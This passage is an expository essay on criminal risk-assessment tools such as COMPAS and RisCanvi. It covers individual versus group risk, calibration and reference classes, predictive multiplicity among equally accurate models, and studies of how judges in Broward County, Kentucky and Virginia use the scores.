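However, the theorem guarantees agreement between forecasters only over an endless series. One could change the forecasts for any finite number of people without failing a test, so the theorem does not fix any particular defendant's figure. No method can guarantee forecasts that will pass the tests, which also depend on which people are in the series and in what order. Dawid concludes that forecasters should not be judged by how close they come to people's objective individual risks, partly because he believes no such risks exist.

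He would keep risk assessment, however. He imagines advising a parole board about a prisoner named Cain. He would consider everything he knew about Cain and other prisoners, then state the odds at which he would bet on Cain committing a violent act. The board need not care about one statistician's bets in general, but it would have some reason to trust this one if his past forecasts had matched the outcomes in many different groups.

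Dawid also accepts that a forecaster may deliberately ignore some of what he knows. The more detail he uses, the fewer similar cases he has to check his forecasts against. A legislature could list the facts that a risk tool may consider, and a prisoner could appeal on the ground that the list left out something important about him. A defendant scored by COMPAS would struggle to argue such an appeal without knowing the weights.

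### Margins of error for one person

In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke tried to quantify the difference between groups and individuals by calculating a margin of error for each score on two tools for predicting violence, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Static-99. Their paper persuaded many psychologists and psychiatrists that such tools provide almost no information about one person. Hart and Cooke later questioned whether courts should admit the tools' results as evidence.

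They used a standard formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. It takes the share of a sample with some outcome and gives a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 percent of the time. If θ is the share in the sample, n is the number of people and z is 1.96, the limits are

[θ + z²/2n ± z√(θ(1 − θ)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

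Among the 129 people with the highest Static-99 scores, 52 percent reoffended. With n = 129, the formula gives a range of 43 to 60 percent for the group. To get a range for one person, Hart, Michie and Cooke kept the 52 percent and set n to 1:

- The first two terms add up to 0.52 + 3.84/2 = 2.44.
- The square root is √(0.52 × 0.48 + 3.84/4) = √1.21 = 1.10, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 2.16.
- The divisor is 1 + 3.84 = 4.84.
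- The limits are (2.44 − 2.16) ÷ 4.84 = 0.06 and (2.44 + 2.16) ÷ 4.84 = 0.95.

On this calculation, the risk of someone with one of these scores lies between 6 and 95 percent. The ranges for other scores were about as wide and overlapped almost completely. Hart, Michie and Cooke concluded that the margins of error made the results for individuals "virtually meaningless."

Hart, Michie and Cooke confused uncertainty about what will happen with uncertainty about its probability, as their own illustration shows. A player wins if a card drawn from an ordinary deck is not a diamond, so his chance is exactly 75 percent. With n = 1, the formula gives a range of 12 to 99 percent for that chance, even though the makeup of the deck is fully known. The player is uncertain only about whether he will win the next deal.

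Mossman and Sellke (2007), in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’*, replied that the formula is meaningless when 1 replaces the size of the sample that produced the rate. They also asked what "individual risk" could mean if all we know about a person is the group he belongs to. He may differ from the others, but if we do not know how, the difference should not affect our decision. Hart, Michie and Cooke accepted some of the criticisms. They said they had improvised a method because the developers had not built the tools in a way that allowed a better one, and they thought their conclusion still stood.

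Hanson and Howard made a related criticism in 2010, arguing that individual intervals do not help decision makers judge how accurate a risk assessment is. The calculation above supports them, because the range is very wide whatever the rate and so cannot be used to tell a good tool from a bad one.

Imrey and Dawid (2014), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, give the most thorough refutation. A sample of one person contains either one reoffender or none, so 0.52 is not a possible result. The formula is also unreliable for so small a sample when the result is possible. Its 95 percent range is 0 to 79 percent if the person does not reoffend and 21 to 100 percent if he does. If his true risk is 20 percent, only the first range includes it, so the method is right 80 percent of the time instead of 95.

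Even a better formula could not do what Hart, Michie and Cooke wanted. Imrey and Dawid compare two imaginary populations. In one, everyone has a 60 percent chance of reoffending. In the other, 60 percent of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If we follow two people chosen at random from either population, there is a 36 percent chance that both reoffend, a 48 percent chance that only one does, and a 16 percent chance that neither does. Larger samples cannot tell the populations apart either, because both always produce the same pattern of results.

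We could tell them apart only by observing the same people repeatedly. Doctors can do that with migraines by recording whether a patient has one in each of many weeks. A court cannot repeatedly release a man under the same conditions to see how often he attacks someone.

Imrey and Dawid therefore separate *individualized* risk from *individual* risk. An individualized risk is the rate among people who share certain recorded facts with the defendant, and with enough data we can estimate it as precisely as we like. An individual risk would be the defendant's own probability, given everything that sets him apart, and we cannot learn it from data with one outcome per person. Hart, Michie and Cooke were right that a tool does not measure individual risk, but wrong to say that it measures that risk with a margin of error of 90 points.

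### Whether a group rate can guide a decision

The critics argue that a group rate can still help us decide what to do about one person. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, makes the case with two sisters who bet on pennies drawn from nine jars. A ticket pays $1 if the next penny was minted in Denver. In one jar, 19 of the 111 pennies drawn so far were, so a fair price is about 17 cents. Neither sister knows what the next penny will be, and each penny is unique, but a sister who ignored the earlier draws would soon lose money. Mossman took the jars' numbers from the data on the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide that Hart, Michie and Cooke had called nearly useless for individuals.

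A choice about people works the same way. Suppose a county has 200 people on probation and 100 places in a program that prevents half of the offenses its participants would otherwise commit. A tool such as COMPAS puts 100 people in a group where 52 percent reoffend and 100 in a group where 13 percent do. With n set to 1, the ranges are 6 to 95 percent and 0 to 84 percent. An official who relied on these ranges would see little difference between the groups and might fill the places by lottery. The program would then reach about 32 future reoffenders and prevent 16 offenses. If the official gave every place to the first group instead, the program would reach 52 and prevent 26 offenses, ten more than the lottery, although nobody would know which individuals it had stopped.

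The defense also works when the rate is uncertain. Mossman and Sellke consider a policy of confining everyone in a category whose reoffending rate exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent and the estimate is 52 percent, with a range of 43 to 60, the true rate may be below the threshold. Acting on the estimate is still reasonable because it is the best guess available.

But this defense assumes that we have already chosen the group. Suppose the court judging the high-risk woman considers a needless detention exactly as bad as a new offense. It should then detain people whose chance of reoffending is above 50 percent. It would detain her if it used the rate for everyone rated higher risk, 61 percent, but release her if it used the rate for women rated high risk, 47.5 percent. If the court detains 1,000 such women, it prevents 475 of them from reoffending and needlessly jails 525.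 The critics have shown that it is rational to act on a group rate, but a court that uses the wrong group will make many avoidable mistakes.

The reference group may also be a poor match because it comes from another place. Mossman notes that people with the same score on a tool reoffend at different rates in different places, so a county cannot assume that the rate in the tool's manual applies there. He agrees with Hart and Cooke that professionals should look beyond the items on a test, but he thinks anyone who adjusts the estimate should have to show that the adjustment improves it.

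### Whether an 8 means the same for everyone

The reference class problem also affects the main argument for calibration as a standard of fairness. Defenders of calibration by race often say that it makes a score "mean the same thing" for Black and white defendants. Hu argues that it does not, because no defendant is only Black or only white. Hu's example is a tool that gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size:

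| Share with the outcome | Man, 35 | Man, 20 | Woman, 35 | Woman, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 90% | 60% | 70% |

The average is 80 percent for Black people, for white people, and for each age group, but it is 92.5 percent for men and 67.5 percent for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. She has an 80 percent chance of the outcome as a white person or as a 20-year-old, a 67.5 percent chance as a woman, and a 70 percent chance as a 20-year-old white woman.

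Hu's argument runs as follows:

1. Calibration by race tells us about averages among Black people and among white people with a given score.
2. It tells us what the score means for Emily only if race is the right reference class for her.
3. It makes scores comparable for everyone only if race is the right reference class for every person scored, so that learning someone's sex or age would never change the estimate.
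4. Nobody has defended that assumption, and it is almost certainly false.

Calibrating the tool for more groups would not fully solve the problem. Unless a tool predicts perfectly, it is miscalibrated for some group, such as the people it was wrong about. If we knew the right reference class for each person, we could look up the rate for that class, and we would no longer need calibration to tell us what a score means.

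The best reply is to make a weaker claim for calibration. In Elzayn and Goldin's formulation, if a score is calibrated for both groups, someone who knows a person's score learns nothing more about the expected outcome by learning which group the person belongs to. This doesn't settle Emily's own risk, but it means that a judge who has only the score has no reason to adjust it for race. If the score isn't calibrated for both groups, decisions based on it are systematically less justified for one group than for the other, and someone could have found and corrected the error.

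This reply fits Dawid's view that every probability depends on what we know. COMPAS scores overstate women's risk compared with men's, and the reply also explains why a woman can reasonably object to that without claiming that sex is the one correct reference class for her.

Hu anticipates a retreat to claims about groups and considers it "cold comfort" to the person being scored. Hu's table supports this more strongly than Hu points out. Among women with a score of 8, the average is 70 percent for Black women and 65 percent for white women. Among men with the same score, it is 90 percent for Black men and 95 percent for white men. So race makes no difference to someone who knows only the score, but it does to someone who also knows the person's sex. A judge can nearly always see more than the score, so calibration by race cannot assure the judge that race has become irrelevant. Researchers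 have developed methods for calibrating a tool within many overlapping groups at once, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

Calibration by race therefore remains a useful test for one kind of error. But it does not give a score the same meaning for every defendant, and lawyers and philosophers who defend tools like COMPAS should stop claiming that it does.

### Judging people by what others did

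Some people would object to Borden's score even if every statistical problem were solved. They think a court should judge her by her own conduct. Her score was high partly because other people who were young, or who resembled her in other ways, had been arrested again, and she had no control over what they did. This objection would apply equally if Borden had reoffended.

Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, warned in 2014 that risk scores might undermine "individualized and equal justice." Hu cites philosophers who think that treating people as instances of a category is an affront to their individuality. Hu also worries that someone who pictures the average woman or the average Black person may overlook those who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Mossman defends the mathematics of risk assessment, but he agrees with readers who dislike confining people on principles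 suited to betting. He points out that this objection is moral or legal, so confidence intervals can neither support nor refute it.

If the objection rules out every inference from other people, it rules out more than risk scores. A judge who has never heard of COMPAS may think Prater dangerous because he has committed armed robbery. But past robberies are evidence of future ones only because other robbers have robbed again. Without such inferences, a court could not predict what anyone will do. It would have to give up bail decisions based on danger as well as risk scores. A few critics might welcome that, but most would not.

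A narrower version would let a court draw on what other people did, but only to interpret the defendant's own choices. The court could count Prater's robberies against him, but not Borden's age against her or a parent's imprisonment against any defendant. This would probably have reversed their scores. It would also make the predictions less accurate, because age is one of the best predictors of rearrest, and some of the resulting harm would fall on future victims. Someone who holds this view has to accept that harm, much as we accept that some guilty people go free because courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

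How much weight the objection should get also depends on how the court uses the score. A sentence expresses blame for a crime, and courts often treat youth as a reason to blame someone less. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a score like Borden's is, in effect, counting her youth against her. An offer of job training involves no blame, and few people would mind receiving one because others like them had found it useful. Pretrial detention falls between the two. Its purpose is to prevent harm, but it locks up someone who hasn't been convicted, and she loses just as much whether or not the judge means it as punishment.

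## When equally accurate models disagree about the same person

In Broward County, COMPAS, a two-input formula and the majority vote of 20 online participants were each right about roughly two-thirds of defendants, but not always the same ones. A county that compares these methods by accuracy has little reason to prefer one, yet its choice determines the label some defendants get. Computer scientists use the term *predictive multiplicity* for cases where equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person. The problem is closely related to the reference class problem, since each model in effect compares a defendant with a different group.

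### Two models that are right equally often

Take ten invented defendants and two models that predict who will reoffend:

| Defendant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| First model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Second model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

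Both models are right about seven people. Each misses two reoffenders and wrongly flags one person who does not reoffend, so their false positive and false negative rates are also the same. But they disagree about defendants 3, 4, 6 and 7. Defendant 6 will not reoffend, and whether he gets a higher-risk label depends on which model the county uses.

The models, each wrong about three people, would have agreed about everyone if they had made the same mistakes, and disagreed about six people if they had made no mistakes in common. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) proved in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* that the share of people on whom two models disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong about a third of defendants could therefore disagree about up to two-thirds of them.

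### How much disagreement the COMPAS data allow

Marx and colleagues measured the actual disagreement with ProPublica's file. They first found the most accurate linear model, which adds up points for facts such as age, sex and prior offenses and predicts a new arrest if the total is high enough. It was wrong about 33.4 percent of the cases they had set aside for testing. They then counted as a competitor any linear model whose error rate on the training cases was at most one percentage point higher than the best model's. They used two measures:

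- *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose prediction at least one competitor would reverse.
- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that could change if the county switched to a single competitor.

Ambiguity was 44 percent and discrepancy was 17 percent. To calculate ambiguity, the researchers took each defendant in turn and searched for the most accurate model that reversed his prediction. If that model was accurate enough, he counted, even if nearly all the others agreed with the original prediction. The result means that a developer could have defended either prediction on grounds of accuracy for 44 percent of defendants, not that 44 percent of predictions were coin flips.

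A developer would probably not notice most of this disagreement. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different settings, they found an ambiguity of only 10 percent and a discrepancy of 7 percent.

The competing models could also weigh the same factors very differently. In one case, the best model predicted that a defendant would be arrested again, while a competitor with the same error rate predicted that he would not. The best model added 0.5 points for being 25 or younger and the competitor added 10.3, although the two made the same prediction for nearly everyone else. Accuracy alone could not determine how much a defendant's youth should count against him.

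Adding a fairness requirement did not narrow the choice to one model either. Marx and colleagues searched the competing models for the one with the smallest racial gap in accuracy and found 102 whose gap was within one percentage point of the smallest.

For violent rearrest, ambiguity was 73 percent for Black defendants and 37 percent for white defendants, so the choice of model could affect a much larger share of Black defendants. The best model was also less accurate for this outcome. It was wrong about 38 percent of cases in a dataset that the researchers had adjusted to contain equal numbers of people with and without a violent rearrest. When the best model is less accurate, equally accurate models can disagree with it about more cases.

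*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) finds similar conflicts among tools that give probabilities, like those between the intensive-care models that Stern described.

### Retraining a model on slightly different data

A prediction can also depend on which sample of people the developer happened to collect. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* by drawing 101 random samples from the same training data, training a model on each, and comparing the models' predictions for people outside the training data.

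Their measure, *self-consistency*, is the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a person. If B₁ of B models predict reoffending and B₀ do not, it equals

1 − 2B₀B₁ ÷ (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when the models' vote is unanimous and about 0.5 when it is evenly split. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, about half of the people in the COMPAS data had a self-consistency below 0.7. Nearly a quarter had a self-consistency close to 0.5, so their predictions were essentially arbitrary. A value below 0.7 can still reflect a large majority, since a vote of 81 to 20 gives only 0.68.

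Cooper and colleagues propose that a tool make no prediction when self-consistency is too low. They used a minimum of 0.75, which requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree. They also tried a version in which each of the 101 models was itself a combination of 51 models:

| Type of model | No prediction | No prediction, using combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 23% | 4% |
| Random forest | 54% | 11% |
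| Decision tree | 63% | 13% |

Much of the instability therefore comes from the type of model. Northpointe's staff have described COMPAS as a logistic regression with some transformed inputs, so the first row is probably the most relevant to it.

When the random forests declined to predict for some people, the error rate on the remaining predictions fell from about 36 percent to 24 percent. Combining models left fewer people without a prediction, but the error rate was higher, at about 31 percent. Combining models can produce a stable answer without adding much evidence for it. If 26 of 51 models predict that someone will reoffend, the majority vote is yes, even though the other 25 predict the opposite.

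Cooper and colleagues also conclude that the COMPAS data are close to fair once researchers account for this instability, because the false positive rates of white and non-white defendants differ by only 2 to 3 points. That conclusion seems to depend on an unusual denominator. In their COMPAS results, each group's false positive and false negative rates add up to its total error rate, as they would if both were shares of everyone in the group. With the usual denominators, their figures for single logistic regressions imply false positive rates of about 29 percent for non-white defendants and 21 percent for white defendants, and false negative rates of about 37 and 53 percent. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* reports similarly small gaps, probably for the same reason.

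### A milder result from Catalan prisons

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studies RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi is a logistic regression on 43 facts about a prisoner, 23 of which, such as education, can change during a sentence. It rates the prisoner as low, medium or high risk, and staff consider this rating in evaluations that inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. Its definition of reoffending is stricter than rearrest because the person must return to prison to serve a sentence for a new crime within five years of release.

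Researchers at the Catalan justice department helped Singh and Castillo turn the legal rules for identifying such cases into an algorithm, which produced a dataset of 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019. They trained simple points-based models on the earlier releases, requiring that progress in prison never raise a person's score, and tested them on the 1,881 releases from 2019. Among models within one percentage point of the best, they looked for those with the most equal error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality, which left 78 models.

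On average, two of these models agreed about 91 percent of prisoners. All 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent, and most of the disagreement concerned people whose scores were near the cutoff. The models gave quite different weights to the same facts.

Singh and Castillo also proved how low the average agreement could be, given the models' error rates. If 78 models were each wrong about 35 percent of people and their mistakes overlapped as little as possible, two of them would agree only about 54 percent of the time on average. The actual models agreed more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they were right.

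Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements helped by excluding models that would have disagreed more. Differences in method probably matter too. For each person, Marx and colleagues searched for a model that would reverse the prediction, while Singh and Castillo counted disagreements among the models they had already found. A prisoner who got the same prediction from all 78 models might still get a different one from an equally accurate model outside the set. Unlike Singh and Castillo, Cooper and colleagues varied the training data, and they found the most disagreement with decision trees and random forests.

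The contrast is also smaller than the 91 percent figure suggests. At least one model gave a different prediction from the others for about 30 percent of prisoners, and this is the figure to compare with the 44 percent that Marx and colleagues found.

### Giving each prisoner the lowest score

For cases where the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of a prisoner's 78 scores. The prisoner is then rated as a likely reoffender only if all 78 models predict it. They compared this rule with RisCanvi, with a single points-based model, and with CatBoost, a more complex method that outside auditors had recommended. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a method classifies correctly. The last two columns apply the error rates to 1,000 releases, with 29 percent reoffending as in the test data:

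| | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 37 | 244 |
| CatBoost | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 331 | 35 |
| Single points-based model | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 197 | 90 |

Compared with the single points-based model, the rule wrongly flags 108 fewer people but misses 41 more reoffenders. Compared with RisCanvi, the current tool, it misses far fewer reoffenders but wrongly flags about five times as many people, even though it is meant to give prisoners the benefit of the doubt.

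Singh and Castillo defend the rule with the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. A prisoner usually cannot see the formula, let alone find an equally good model that would have rated him lower. The rule gives him the result that a successful appeal would have. This argument is good when a high score leads to punishment, but weaker when it gives access to help.

The training data may partly explain the favorable results. For releases from 2015 to 2018, the data included only people who had returned to prison, because the five-year follow-up for the others was incomplete. This made reoffending look more common than it was, so any method that lowered the scores would have corrected some of the error. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that this helped. They compared their rule with combining the models, choosing one at random, and using the highest score, but not with raising one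 model's cutoff, which might have worked as well.

The rule's result also depends on how many models the developer trains. An extra model can lower a prisoner's lowest score but cannot raise it. Any agency that adopted the rule would have to decide in advance which models count.

### Calibration in many groups at once

Other researchers have looked for ways to rule out some of the competing models. One method is *multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. It requires a tool to be calibrated in every group on a list, and the groups can overlap.

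A developer can get there by repeated correction:

1. List the groups, such as women, people under 25, and women under 25.
2. Within each group, compare each stated probability with the share of people given it who reoffended.
3. If the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, change the probability for those people to match.
4. Check all the groups again, and repeat until every difference is within the tolerance.

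The process must end because each correction reduces the squared error. It would fix errors like COMPAS's overstatement of women's risk. A judge who knows a woman's score would then have no reason to revise it based on her membership in any listed group.

But two multicalibrated models can still disagree about her. Take 400 invented people and two models, one based on work and the other on housing:

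| | People | Reoffended | Work model | Housing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No job, unstable housing | 100 | 90 | 70% | 70% |
| No job, stable housing | 100 | 50 | 70% | 30% |
| Job, unstable housing | 100 | 50 | 30% | 70% |
| Job, stable housing | 100 | 10 | 30% | 30% |

If the pattern is the same for men and women at every age, both models are equally accurate and are calibrated for every group defined by sex and age. Yet a woman with stable housing and no job has a 70 percent risk under one model and 30 percent under the other.

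Adding work and housing to the list of groups would expose the errors in both models. But no list can include everything, and some groups have too few members to check.

### Forecasts that no test can refute

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) approaches the problem through tests that try to tell a model's forecasts from reality. Suppose we toss a coin for each person, weighted to match the model's forecast, and record the result as an invented outcome. Each test receives the person's record with either the real outcome or the invented one. The model is *outcome indistinguishable* for a given set of tests if none of them gives noticeably different results for real and invented outcomes.

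The work model above would fail a test that counts people who reoffended and had neither a job nor stable housing. They make up 22.5 percent of the real cases (90 of 400) but would make up only about 17.5 percent of the invented ones (70 of 400). The model would pass any test that considered only sex, age and work.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels, depending on what the tester can see:

- the person's record and an outcome;
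- the model's forecast for that person as well;
- its forecasts for anyone else the tester asks about;
- the model's code.

They proved that the second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. A model need not be much more complex than the tests it has to pass at the first two levels, but under plausible assumptions it sometimes must be much more complex at the last two. A model could therefore pass every test of its past forecasts and still fail once a tester can run it on new cases.

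Dwork and colleagues conclude that people who audit risk tools for courts should be able to query the tools directly. ProPublica could not do this with COMPAS.

Passing these tests means only that nobody can use them to refute a defendant's forecast. The forecast may still differ from his true risk, which Imrey and Dawid showed cannot be determined from data with one outcome per person.

### Using disagreement to improve the models

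Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use the disagreement between two models to find their errors. Their procedure works like this:

1. Find the people whose two forecasts differ by more than a chosen margin. Put those with a higher forecast from the first model in one group and those with a higher forecast from the second in another.
2. Compare the average forecasts with the actual rate of reoffending in each group. The two averages differ by more than the margin, so at least one must be wrong by more than half of it.
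3. Choose the model and group with the largest error, giving more weight to larger groups, and shift that model's forecasts for the group by the amount of the error.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than the margin for only a small share of people.

In the example above, with a margin of 10 points, the models disagree about 200 people. Of the 100 with stable housing and no job, 50 reoffended, so the work model's forecast is 20 points too high and the housing model's is 20 points too low. The errors are reversed for people with a job and unstable housing. After four corrections, both models give all 200 people a risk of 50 percent, and each model's mean squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.19.

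If two equally accurate models disagree widely, at least one of them can be improved. This is consistent with the findings of Marx and colleagues, who considered only linear models. A corrected model is the original formula plus exceptions for certain groups, so it may no longer be linear. A county that insists on a simple points system might not be able to use it.

Roth and colleagues emphasize that the procedure guarantees that the models will agree, but not that their forecasts will be correct. Both corrected models still assign a 70 percent risk to people with neither a job nor stable housing, although 90 percent of these people reoffended. The procedure never checked those forecasts because the models agreed on them.

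The guarantee also requires a lot of data. Suppose a county wanted assurance that the forecasts would differ by more than 20 points for at most 10 percent of people. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, the formula gives a requirement of about 200,000 cases that neither developer had used for training, far more than the 7,214 people in ProPublica's file.

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models for COMPAS and four other datasets. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. In nearly all cases, no disagreements remained.

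However, Behzad and colleagues counted two forecasts as disagreeing only if they differed by more than 20 points. Forecasts of 41 and 59 percent would count as agreement, even though a court that detains people above 50 percent would detain the defendant under only one of the models. A smaller margin would reduce this problem but not remove it, because two nearly identical forecasts can still fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. Behzad and colleagues mention a 2024 extension by Du and others that also makes the models agree on the resulting decisions.

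With more than two models, the result depends on the order in which the procedure compares them, so a choice unrelated to the defendants can affect their forecasts. On the COMPAS data, changing the order sometimes altered the remaining ambiguity and discrepancy by more than 10 percentage points.

Roth and colleagues also propose a "contestable" model. Anyone could challenge it by naming a group for which its forecasts are wrong on average, and the model would change if the data confirmed the error. A defendant could use this process if he belonged to a large enough group with the same complaint, but his own outcome would not be enough to prove an error.

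They consider what to tell Kasey, an imagined man among the 1 percent of people about whom two models still disagree. They can promise him only that few others are in his position, which makes it practical for a court to treat his case differently. The court could refer him to a panel of experts, which would help only if the experts predicted better than the models. Or it could use the forecast more favorable to him, as Singh and Castillo propose. That rule would miss few additional reoffenders if it applied to 1 percent of people instead of 30 percent.

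## What judges do with the scores

A risk score affects a defendant only if someone acts on it, and John Hurley, a judge in Broward County, said he had come to ignore the scores. Researchers have used court records, a randomized trial, laboratory experiments and interviews to study how judges respond to risk scores. Only a few of these studies concern COMPAS. Most concern simpler tools that have published formulas and often come with a recommendation to release the defendant.

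### Broward County before and after COMPAS

In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compiled more than ten thousand Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS to study how often judges ordered confinement as part of a sentence. To decide which cases were comparable, they drew a directed acyclic graph, a diagram whose arrows show which facts about a case they think influence others.

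Compared with similar people before the county had the scores, people whom COMPAS rated low risk were much less likely to be confined, and those it rated high risk were much more likely to be. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened.

It may seem odd that a change could help both groups and still increase the disparity. Suppose that judges used to confine 40 percent of each race, and that they now confine 50 percent of people rated higher risk and 20 percent of people rated low risk. With the labels from ProPublica's file, the result would be:

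| | Rated higher risk | Confined before | Confined after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 59% | 40% | 38% |
| White defendants | 35% | 40% | 30% |

The confinement rates are invented, but Bahl and colleagues propose this mechanism, in which judges treat everyone with the same label alike and white defendants get the low label more often.

Broward County adopted COMPAS because its jails were crowded, so it may also have been trying to confine fewer people in other ways at the same time. Comparing two periods cannot easily separate the effect of those efforts from the effect of the scores.

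The second problem is that nobody had a score in the earlier period. A man with a high score may have told the interviewer about drug use or unemployment that does not appear in his court record. If judges have always been harsher on such men, he is more likely to go to jail than the average man from the earlier period with the same record, even if his judge never saw the score. This could explain some of the contrast between low and high scores.

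Third, the county says it does not use COMPAS for sentencing. David Scharf of the Broward sheriff's office said in ProPublica's article, which Outlook India reprinted: "We don't think the [risk assessment] factors have any bearing on a sentence." The scores could still affect sentences indirectly. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides* that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty, so a score that keeps someone in jail before trial can make a conviction more likely.

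Other evidence suggests that Broward judges sometimes used the scores in bail decisions. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* cites a 2018 study by Bo Cowgill, which found that they did and that longer detention affects what defendants do later, including whether they reoffend. A high score may therefore change the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a man with a high score loses his job because he was detained and then steals, his score counts as a correct prediction in ProPublica's data.

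Wisconsin uses COMPAS at sentencing. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a student thesis that combines state data with interviews, found that a person's COMPAS risk level may not correspond to the length of their sentence. This is only weak evidence that judges ignore the score, because sentence length depends heavily on how serious the crime was, and a murderer with a low score will still serve longer than a shoplifter with a high one.

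### Kentucky's recommendation to release

Kentucky offers a cleaner test, because the state changed what it told judges to do without changing the formula. Pretrial staff added up points from twelve questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending counted for 7 points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse for 2. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges saw the category but not the score.

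In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants in the low and moderate risk categories. It also required judges to consider a defendant's risk category, which some had not been doing.

Megan Stevenson, who first studied the change, found that it had much less effect than the legislature might have expected. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by only 4, from 63 to 67 percent. Stevenson also found that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

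Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied the same law and found a large effect. Judges became 50 percent more likely to waive money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. McKay reports that judges waived it in 32 percent of these cases just before the law, so an increase of that size would raise the rate to about 48 percent.

The two findings are compatible because many people who owe bail pay it and go home. Before the law, nearly two-thirds of these defendants got out, although judges had waived bail for only about a third. Some of the new waivers must have gone to people who would have paid, which saved them money but did not change whether they were in jail.

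Albright wanted to know whether judges were responding to the prediction or to the recommendation. The cutoff between moderate and high risk helps to separate the two. A man with a pending case (7 points), no verified local address (2), a prior misdemeanor conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) would have 13 points, which put him in the moderate category. After June 2011, the law recommended releasing him without money bail. If he had also once missed court over a criminal traffic violation, he would have had 14 points and no recommendation. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are almost equally risky, so if judges began treating them differently after June 2011, the law was probably the reason.

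For cases near the cutoff, lenient decisions rose by around 40 percent. But some of that increase might have come from judges who were looking at the risk category for the first time. To account for this, Albright examined the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the category changes but the recommendation stays the same. Decisions there suggested that judges had already been using the categories in about 80 percent of cases. After this adjustment, the recommendation itself accounted for an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

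A second check supports the same conclusion. Waivers rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors, even though judges could tell without a formula that these people were low risk.

Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because a judge can point to the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. If this is right, a county's instructions about a score may matter as much as the score. COMPAS sorts people into bands, but an agency has to decide what a judge should do with someone in the medium band, so two counties with identical software could end up with very different jail populations.

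In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers compared defendants booked just before and just after another court system adopted a risk score, and found a similar shift toward leniency. More defendants were released without paying bail, and fewer stayed in jail. Poor defendants accounted for most of the change. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, but there were signs of a small rise in nonviolent offenses.

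### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk tool for felony sentencing in 2003 to divert low-risk people from prison. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac studied its effects, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi include their study in a 2026 review. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

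One reason judges departed from the scores is that they were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky. This was a mistake in terms of predicting reoffending, but the judges may have thought young people were less to blame. Judges will seem to ignore a tool that measures only risk whenever it conflicts with their other aims at sentencing.

A later study of Virginia found more favorable results. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that Yi-Jen Ho examined over 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. Recommending an alternative such as probation made low-risk people 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Jail terms fell by nearly a month on average.

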